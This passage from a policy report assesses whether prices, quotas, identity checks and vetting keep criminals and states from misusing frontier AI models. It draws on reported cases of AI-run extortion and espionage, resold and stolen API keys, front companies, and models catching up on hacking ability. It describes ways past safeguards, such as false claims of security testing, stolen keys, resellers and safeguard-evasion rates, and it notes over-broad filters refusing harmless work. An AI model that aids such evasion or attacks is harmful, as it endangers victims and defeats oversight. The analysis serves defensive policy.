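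Most information about the programmes comes from the companies that run them. These companies have commercial reasons to present vetting as effective, since vetting lets them sell capabilities that would otherwise be too dangerous to release. Their reports may be honest, but outsiders cannot verify them.

Finally, there is no comparison group for measuring the effect of vetting. JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation would not have attacked anyone with Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had given it to them without checks. Anthropic could measure the benefit for defenders by admitting equally qualified applicants from the Red Team Access queue in random order and comparing how many flaws the early and late groups fix. Attacks are too rare for this method to measure the effect on misuse well. A more practical test would be to copy Findley, Nielson and Sharman's shell-company experiment by having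 outside researchers, with the provider's consent, apply under invented identities and count how many applications succeed.

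## Do the controls stop states and organised criminals?

The lack of reported attacks by vetted members is weak evidence that vetting works. Cases of people misusing the companies' ordinary products are more informative. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The best-documented cases give some idea of whether a higher price, a quota, an identity check or vetting would have kept those users out.

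These cases are not a representative sample. Companies choose which ones to publish and can publish only what they noticed, so the most careful misusers may be missing. The cases also exclude people who gave up when a provider asked for a passport.

### Six reported cases

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says that Claude searched for weak points, collected passwords, helped choose which data to steal and worked out how much to demand. The criminal threatened to publish the data and asked for between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic seems to have found the campaign by actively looking for misuse, since the report says "ad hoc threat hunting" uncovered it. If just one of the 17 victims paid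 the lowest demand, the criminal earned an average of about $4,400 per attack, or 52 times the $85 that each of AISI's long attack runs cost. Seventeen such runs would fit within the combined monthly spending caps of three of Anthropic's Start accounts.

In September 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Claude's tasks included finding flaws, exploiting them and analysing stolen data, according to MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, and Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* says it did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber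 espionage campaign* (2025) says the company's threat intelligence team identified the campaign. Thirty attempts at $85 each would cost $2,550. Even at $12,500 each, Breunig's overestimate, they would cost $375,000, which a state can easily afford.

In the third case, OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online propaganda campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. The reports gave OpenAI evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that the operator used more than one AI model at different stages, so losing ChatGPT would not have ended the operation.

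The fourth case is organised crime in the usual sense and involves ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. According to Anthropic, suspected affiliates used Claude in 2026 to break into companies and search for valuable data. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. During several break-ins, the attackers also stole the victims' API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use its AI account, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

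A China-based app studio ran a fraud that depended much more on volume. It operated more than 20 dating apps that promised real people, but Claude played the characters behind about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters, which had sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. If each message used 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens at Opus prices, the messages cost about $14,750, or 59 cents per person. A studio that earned $2 per person would lose money if the price rose above about 3.4 times that level.

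The last case began in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's biology filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, to be hosted by a military research institute, aimed to alter how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and this kind of research can also help develop vaccines.

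The table gives a judgement on whether each control would probably have stopped the misuse on the provider's own models, if the provider had applied it as strictly as Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2026. The price column covers increases of up to five times. The vetting column is based on the assumption that the provider reserved its riskiest cyber and biology help for approved customers and that its filters held for everyone else. An asterisk marks an inference.

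| Case | How the provider found it | Higher price | Quota | Identity check | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Staff went looking for misuse* | No* | No* | Possibly* | Probably* |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Anthropic's threat intelligence team | No* | No* | No* | Delay only* |
| Chinese police propaganda, 2026 | Not stated | No* | No* | Possibly* | No, it needed only ordinary writing* |
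| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Not stated | No, victims paid for some of the use | Only on each stolen key* | No, some keys belonged to real customers | Probably* |
| Dating apps, 2026 | Not stated | Possibly* | Possibly* | Delay only* | No, it needed only ordinary conversation* |
| Virology platform, 2026 | A blocked request, then an investigation | No* | No* | Delay only* | Probably, for the riskiest help* |

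Vetting performs best of the controls in the table because it checks claims that a model can't verify. Both the extortionist and the Chinese espionage group told Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic's Red Team Access tier would have required evidence of past work, which the extortionist probably lacked but a state could have prepared in advance.

None of the misusers in Anthropic's September 2026 report needed a restricted model. Apart from one distillation campaign, they all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. This is consistent with vetting and filters protecting the strongest models, but people could still do serious harm without those models. The controls help most when weaker models are much less useful for the task. In one such case, filters on the stronger models blocked a researcher's work on bird flu, so the researcher could get help only from Sonnet 4 and Haiku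 4.5. Anthropic judged that help to be mostly clerical.

### When someone else pays

Price does not deter an attacker who uses a stolen API key, because the key's owner gets the bill. The attacker's requests also look like the owner's, and the attacker can sell the key afterwards. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, who ran a month-long campaign in spring 2026 entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which revealed people's political opinions.

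An identity check would not have helped, because the keys belonged to genuine customers. Their spending limits might have helped, because a key from a Start account can be used for only five full $85 runs a month. A key from a Scale account, however, could be used for more than 2,300.

Quotas also do little against groups that pool their accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked espionage group that used tools to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and share the cost. Another group tried to obtain premium accounts in bulk through free trials. North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits for them.

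### Resold access at a tenth of the price

People can buy access from someone who already has an account instead of stealing one. The resale market exists mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell their models in China, where many programmers and students want them. Qian found that resellers usually charge 70 to 90% less than the official price, and that some offer Claude for a tenth of it. Resellers advertise openly on shopping sites, GitHub and Telegram.

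Some resellers can charge so little because they split one flat-rate subscription among several customers or pay for accounts with stolen cards. Chinese developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit by selling records of customers' conversations, though Qian could not verify how common this is.

Buyers who use resale services do not always get the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three popular ones in depth. They checked 24 endpoints, each offering one model through one service, using a test that identifies a model from its answers. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

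Fake models waste an attacker's money and time, but not enough to cancel out the discount. At a tenth of the official price, an $85 run costs $8.50. If 11 in 24 runs used a model too weak to succeed, each genuine run would cost about $16, still less than a fifth of the official price. The proportion of fakes could be higher or lower, since Zhang and colleagues tested only three services and did not test Claude.

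People who evade the controls can therefore pay less than honest customers. In the dating-app example, a 90% discount would cut the cost from 59 cents a person to about 6 cents, and the official price would have to rise about 34-fold before the studio lost money. The studio did buy its access through resellers. Price is therefore unlikely to stop even the case most sensitive to it.

Raising the price could also expand the resale market. If a provider doubled the cost of a run from $85 to $170 and resellers kept their 90% discount, the saving from using a reseller would grow from $76.50 to $153. More customers with harmless projects would have a reason to switch, and misusers would be harder to spot among them.

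The provider's other difficulty is that it sees the reseller instead of the user. In one case, Anthropic found that a single account was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, and that they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them, a virologist, had used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A passport check on that account would have identified the reseller, or someone whose identity the reseller was using, but not the virologist.

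The provider can still read what passes through the account, which is how Anthropic discovered the chikungunya platform. But it loses this ability when it has agreed not to keep a customer's data. After Anthropic's bans, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with such agreements. A provider that makes these agreements needs to know who the partner's customers are, or at least make the partner responsible for checking.

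Resold access has become part of ordinary cybercrime. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen keys and logins to resellers and to attackers who use them for break-ins. The attacks in its report used familiar methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, but AI made them faster and cheaper. Better enforcement against resellers would affect only some of these attackers, because others steal keys themselves or can switch to an open-weight model.

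### How a state agency can pass by proxy

A state agency can get access through a company it sets up with real staff and a real office, or by paying a contractor who already has an account. Anthropic found that a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali, had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. If the consultant had a genuine passport and no criminal record, they would have passed an identity check.

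Anthropic banned the consultant, but the agency had already installed the system on its own computers, where the system ran on a local AI model. The ban stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the surveillance. To prevent this kind of misuse, screening has to succeed before the customer finishes the software.

States can also steal the identities they need. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and links the group to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group used AI to run phishing campaigns and to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. In one break-in, it stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government. Anthropic does not report that the group used these records to open accounts, but a state with such a collection would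 have many names to use. In July 2026, Microsoft had described part of the campaign, which reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic published its account in September and does not explain how it first found the group.

A state can keep applying through new front companies after earlier ones are rejected. If a vetting programme rejects 90% of front companies and its decisions are independent, a state that sets up 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one approved. The provider can reduce this chance by looking for connections between applicants, such as shared addresses or staff, so that one rejection counts against the others. Vetting also works better when the provider admits only organisations it already knows, as Anthropic did at the start of Project Glasswing. A front company could not easily pass as a well-known organisation such as JPMorganChase, though a state could still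 recruit one of the bank's employees.

### What screening still achieves

Screening forces a determined state to spend time and money and to take risks, but it cannot keep the state out for good. How much a delay matters depends on the task. The chikungunya operator lost only a few days, which matters little to a research programme that lasts years but much more to an attacker who wants to use a newly published software flaw before companies install the fix.

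A group that opens more accounts also has more chances to make a mistake. If a provider has a 5% chance of recognising each new account, a group that opens 50 has a 92% chance of having at least one noticed. Investigators can then look for other accounts linked to it. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for armed drones, although the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

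Providers can sometimes recognise a known group before it uses their models. In October 2024, a North Korean group that lures programmers with fake job offers opened four Claude accounts. Its internet connections matched ones that Google and a security firm had already reported, and Anthropic's automated checks immediately banned two of the accounts. The group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The checks didn't need identity documents because other companies had shared information about the group. The early ban kept the group from using Claude, but it still went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers.

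Criminals have also failed to get restricted models. In 2026, a Russian-speaking group that had previously stolen from hotel booking and payment companies attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It stole API keys from at least one, but its stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic reports that the group tried more than a dozen routes and all failed. By contrast, the people who used Mythos Preview without permission included a worker at an Anthropic contractor, so having a useful contact may help more than hacking skill.

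### A small group without contacts

Screening has the best chance of stopping a small, isolated group, which has few identities to apply with. If each member of a group of four applied separately to the vetting programme in the earlier example, with its 10% chance of approving an impostor, the group would have a 34% chance of getting someone in, compared with 88% for the state with 20 front companies. The members would also be applying under their real names, so a rejected application could lead the police to them.

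Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use the same resellers as a Chinese programmer and reach a frontier model without leaving a trace at the provider. This is a serious objection to relying on identity checks for ordinary access, because a buyer can find a reseller on a shopping site without any criminal contacts. But the buyer has to trust the reseller. According to Anthropic, one Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details. Even an honest reseller may keep a complete record of what the buyer asked, which is a risk for anyone planning an attack in secret.

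Resold access to an ordinary model also comes with the provider's filters, which the group would have to get past to get help with a dangerous pathogen. To avoid the filters, the group would need an account with relaxed biology safeguards, which OpenAI gives only to vetted organisations. A state could arrange this through a real laboratory, but the group would have to recruit an approved scientist or steal an approved account.

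Technical skill can partly make up for a lack of contacts, as it did for the hacktivist who ran a campaign with stolen keys. But those keys came from ordinary customers, who are numerous and often careless. Laboratories with approved biology access are far fewer, and they must tell OpenAI promptly if they suspect an outsider is using that access.

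## How long does restricted access help once open-weight models catch up?

A small group that fails vetting can download an open-weight model instead, if one is just as capable. So can a spammer facing a higher price or an attacker facing an identity check. Restricting a hosted model therefore prevents harm mainly until someone releases a comparable open-weight model.

By the displacement formula from the first section, restricting access prevents less harm as open-weight models catch up. Suppose nine in ten blocked attackers switch to the best open-weight model. While that model is 30% as useful to them as the restricted one, the restriction prevents 73% of the harm that all the blocked attackers would have done. Once the two models are equally useful, the restriction prevents only 10%, which is the share from attackers who don't switch.

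### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding a hosted model that did about as well, and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI did this for DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which is from the Chinese company Z.ai. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded novice to requiring an expert. GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

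Other groups have reached similar figures by different methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several hacking benchmarks into one score and found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research rated 291 tasks by how long they take a person and found open models about 5.7 months behind. The length of tasks the best models could handle was also doubling every 5.7 months, so on this measure open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best models can. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate the lag of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

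| Study | What it compared | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber capabilities | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Combined benchmark score | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of task | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
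| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's new range. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

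An average can also obscure the difference between completing an attack once and completing it reliably. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated company network once in ten attempts, but in that joint assessment by CAISI and AISI it reached only step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that took full control, whereas the leading models did so for about 20. Low reliability matters less to an attacker with many possible victims. At one success in ten, someone who attacks ten similar networks has a 65% chance of taking over at least one.

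### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both models share the same base, and every gain came from further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). An open-weight developer can therefore catch up quickly without building a new model from scratch.

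Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both models at developing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai tested the public versions of the American models, safeguards may have lowered their scores.

On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Safeguards on open-weight models are generally weak, and in the researchers' simulated tests simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

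Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but outside testers also rate the model highly. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That is the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though it is still behind the leading hosted models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

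It is less clear that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. If Barry's gap of six to seven months is counted back from the August release, GLM-5.3 matches the best hosted models of about February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both accounts could be right, because an index averages many skills, and a model can catch up in writing exploits while still trailing in others.

### What is a few months' delay worth?

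Delay prevents two kinds of harm. Some misuse, such as help with phishing, would go on month after month, and the restriction prevents it for as long as the lag lasts. The other kind comes from software flaws that attackers would find with the model. If defenders fix a flaw before attackers get a comparable model, the benefit is permanent. Roughly,

harm avoided = *M* × *L* + *N* × *q* × *v*

where *M* is the continuing harm prevented each month, *L* is the lag in months, *N* is the number of flaws attackers would find, *q* is the share of them that defenders fix in time and *v* is the average harm from a flaw left open. If defenders fix a fraction *r* of the remaining flaws each month, then

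*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*L*

The best public clue to *r* is Anthropic's scan of open-source software. About six weeks after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If they had received every report on the first day, the patching rate would be about 10% a month. Many reports arrived later, so the true rate was probably higher, and the table also shows 30%. To show how the parts of the formula compare, the table uses invented amounts: the restriction prevents $10 million of continuing harm a month, and attackers would find 1,000 flaws that each lead to $100,000 of harm.

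| Lag | Value of delay alone | Flaws fixed at 10% a month | Total value | Flaws fixed at 30% a month | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $40 million | 34% | $74 million | 76% | $116 million |
| 6 months | $60 million | 47% | $107 million | 88% | $148 million |
| 10 months | $100 million | 65% | $165 million | 97% | $197 million |

With these numbers, fast repair with a four-month lag is worth more than slow repair with a six-month lag. The table somewhat overstates the value of repairs because it assumes attackers would use every open flaw as soon as they had the model. Some flaws would go unnoticed, and after a general release defenders would fix others before anyone exploited them.

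Just under five months passed between the launch of Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. At a rate of 10% of the remaining flaws a month, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% by the time anyone could download the model, even if they had known about every flaw from the start.

AI companies can lengthen the lag a little by stopping competitors from copying their models through distillation. Developers of open-weight models can control it more directly by delaying the release of their weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights during two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. But at 10% a month,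 maintainers would fix only about 5% of the remaining flaws in two weeks.

### A repair counts only once users install it

Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix in the code before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could use this delay to attack Firefox, which has about 200 million users. The model produced a working attack for about $1,000 of computing, at most a tenth of Murray and colleagues' price for a ready-made exploit. The attacks worked on all six versions of the browser current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop.

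Mozilla had already used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws, but users were exposed because finished fixes had not yet reached them. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent roughly $100,000, although a better model might succeed (*GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026)). That sum is more than nine times the break-even price of the ransomware crew described earlier.

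In the formula, time spent waiting for updates is subtracted from the lag. If users take two months to install a repair, a six-month lag leaves four months of useful work. At 10% a month, the share of flaws fixed in time falls from 47% to 34%. Hospitals and factories that update their machines once a year would get almost nothing from the head start.

Maintainers often agree to keep a flaw confidential while they prepare a fix, but this secrecy is also becoming less dependable. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public fix, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". A long list of reported but unfixed flaws is therefore dangerous even if nobody steals it, because a careless remark about one of them may be enough for an attacker to find it.

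### Is it futile to restrict hosted models?

Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restriction is "a losing battle", because open-weight models are only a few months behind hosted ones and attackers can adapt them to suit their purposes better. To stop the technology spreading, the United States and China would have to cooperate more closely than they have on other disputes. But defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. Saxe would therefore give the public the full hacking abilities of hosted models and rely on monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

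Saxe also expects attackers to avoid hosted models because the companies that run them monitor use and block attackers. But several of the attackers in the previous section used Claude despite the monitoring. Some of them may since have moved to GLM-5.3.

The argument about defenders is stronger, because a restriction that keeps most of them out also slows repairs. In the table, raising the repair rate from 10% to 30% a month adds $41 million to the value of a six-month lag. If wide access to a monitored model raised the rate that much, it would be better than a small vetted programme as long as the attackers who slipped through did less than $41 million of additional harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved partway towards wide, monitored access with their filtered public models and security products.

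AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare. On this view each restriction can be temporary, because the companies can restrict the next model too. If they keep doing so and the lag stays at six months, defenders will always have tools six months ahead of any that attackers can download. Each new level of ability renews this benefit but also adds to the backlog of flaws to fix. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, more than half the flaws from one round are still open when the next begins.

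Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the research organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Each claim is plausible for a different kind of defender. A technology company with its own engineers can start using a new open model within days, while a hospital may wait months for its suppliers.

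There is now some evidence of what happens when such a model becomes freely available. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that this had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little visible effect, and Lambert thought that even an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. A run of critical flaws then followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

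Two months without a disaster is some evidence against the worst forecasts. It is weaker evidence about the value of the delay, because nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded if defenders had not had that time to prepare. Lambert notes that finding an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack, so any harm may appear some time after attackers download the model.

### Does the argument hold for biology?

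None of the lag figures in the table covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. CAISI did put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, which answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show that GLM-5.2 answers such questions more readily but not whether its answers would work.

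General science scores are a rough substitute for measuring how much a model could help someone make a pathogen. On a set of graduate-level questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. On problems styled after international science olympiads, the scores were 74.5% and 83.0%. Open-weight models therefore seem close behind on textbook knowledge. But someone trying to make a pathogen would more likely get stuck on practical laboratory problems, which these tests do not cover.

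Defenders can repair a software flaw in days, but new vaccines, better ventilation and disease surveillance take years. If a programme of such defences needed five years of steady work, a six-month lag before open-weight models caught up would cover a tenth of it. The lag could be too short even for screening DNA orders, which is comparatively simple. The new US screening policy does not take full effect until October 2027. If a company restricted a new model in December 2026 and an open-weight equivalent followed six months later, the equivalent would arrive about four months before the policy took full effect.

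The harm prevented while the restriction lasts could still be large. Suppose that unrestricted access to a model would add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, so a six-month delay would save 500 lives on average. These odds are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones, but a restriction that affects a few thousand biologists could be worthwhile at much lower odds. Each month of delay would then matter more than in cybersecurity but, unlike in cybersecurity, would do little to make the next release safer.

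An open-weight model also stays dangerous for longer in biology than in cybersecurity, because companies repair the software flaws that an old model can find, whereas the biology of a pathogen hardly changes. A developer who publishes a model with dangerous biological skills makes them available to everyone while defences are still being built. Developers would therefore do better to leave those skills out of open-weight models, or to hold such models back until the defences are ready, than to rely on open-weight models being a few months behind. DNA suppliers' checks would still help in the meantime, because a group that has the model's advice must also obtain the material.

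## What do these controls cost legitimate users?

A control that keeps a dangerous group away from biology help also gets in the way of biologists who need that help for honest work. How much an honest user loses depends on what else they can use. If a hosted model is worth *B* dollars a month to a student, and the best substitute is a fraction *e* as useful, losing access costs the student

*B* × (1 − *e*)

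A student who gets $100 of value from a frontier model, and could get 80% of that from an open-weight one, loses $20 of value if a control blocks their access. When the substitute is that good, a blocked spammer can switch to it too. Controls therefore tend to hurt honest users most where they prevent the most misuse, which is in work that only the strongest models can do. If they block someone who would have fixed security flaws, the people who rely on the flawed software also lose.

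### Prices and quotas

A high price mainly excludes people with little money, whatever they want the model for. One of the $85 runs in AISI's tests would cost less than 1% of a month's income for a programmer who earns $10,000 a month, but 28% for one who earns $300. If the price rose fivefold, a run would cost the first programmer about 4% of a month's income and the second just over six weeks' income. Volunteers who maintain free software can have the same problem in rich countries, since no customer pays for their security checks. A student can often wait a few months for the same ability to get cheaper, but a maintainer who waits leaves flaws open to attackers who can already afford to look for them.

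Quotas may never affect the student, but they can delay a maintainer who wants to do one $85 run on each of 20 programs, or $1,700 of use. Anthropic's Start tier allows five such runs a month, so the work would stretch into a fourth month unless Anthropic moved the maintainer to a higher tier. A security team responding to a break-in cannot spread its work over months.

In the first week of July 2026, Claude subscribers on the Pro, Max and Team plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After that they had to buy credits to use it. Someone who used their whole allowance evenly over five working days would have run out of Fable halfway through Wednesday. Anthropic did not present this quota as a safety measure.

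### Identity checks

OpenAI and Anthropic require an original physical identity document, so a refugee who fled without a passport may fail the check. Individuals who apply to Daybreak must also be at least 18, pay for a subscription and own a hardware security key. A person who loses every key and recovery code can lose the account permanently.

It can be hard to get a mistake corrected. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a member describes losing access through a fault in OpenAI's verification process after having been approved for more than a month. The member says they reapplied as instructed and the system ruled them ineligible. One complaint is not evidence of how common such cases are, but the same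 limits on support staff would apply to any honest applicant whom the system wrongly rejects.

Identity checks also create a store of documents that thieves would want, including photos of customers' faces, which can't be changed like a stolen password. Suppose a provider checks all million customers in the earlier screening example, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the documents. On average, 10,000 people a year would have their documents exposed so that the provider could catch 80 misusers. Checking only the 5,000 customers who ask for dangerous capabilities would reduce the average to 50.

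Records of what customers ask are sensitive as well. In June, Anthropic said that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". Law firms and hospitals, which must keep client and patient information confidential, may find this retention rule the hardest to accept.

### Who gets through vetting?

Project Glasswing's launch partners included some of the largest technology companies. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud platforms. Billions of people depend on these companies' software, so their inclusion doesn't prove favouritism. But Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* points out that there was no full public list of members, so outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had passed over equally important organisations with weaker ties to it.

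OpenAI accepts individuals only in the lower tier of Daybreak, Blue, and reserves the higher tier, Red, for businesses. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. An independent researcher therefore has to do sensitive work with an older model, while a security firm with Red access can use the newest. Offering to pay more may not help, because OpenAI says that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access.

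Location can rule out an applicant before anyone considers their work. OpenAI cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. It also limits its ordinary API to a list of supported countries and warns that it may block accounts that use the service from anywhere else. These limits can shut out water companies in unsupported countries, which need protection as much as those in supported ones.

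Defenders who fail vetting or never apply have to work with the public models' filters. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than at any previous launch. Users complained that the safeguards were too broad. A filter that Anthropic added in June flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, so the programmer gets a worse answer instead of none. OpenAI similarly warned that GPT-5.6's safeguards could delay or refuse legitimate security work. Neither company said how often these problems occur, so the burden on legitimate users is hard to compare with the misuse prevented.

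### CISA's two months without Mythos

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. Two weeks after Anthropic launched Glasswing, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA did not have Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency had it, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The outsiders in the online forum had also been using the model since launch day.

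Anthropic may not have been the main cause. It had briefed CISA on the model, and the White House's national cyber director was negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, although Axios could not establish whether turmoil there had slowed the agency down.

CISA got full access around 10 June, about nine weeks after the launch, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House had not yet told the agency how to use the model. In July, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CISA was scanning government code with Mythos. OpenAI has since made access much simpler for public bodies. Under a policy it announced in September, every verified government entity gets Blue at half price.

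### Credits for defenders

AI companies have offset their prices for many defenders by giving them credits, which pay for use of the companies' own models.

| Programme | Value | Who can benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing credits | Up to $100 million | Members and other participants in the Mythos Preview trial |
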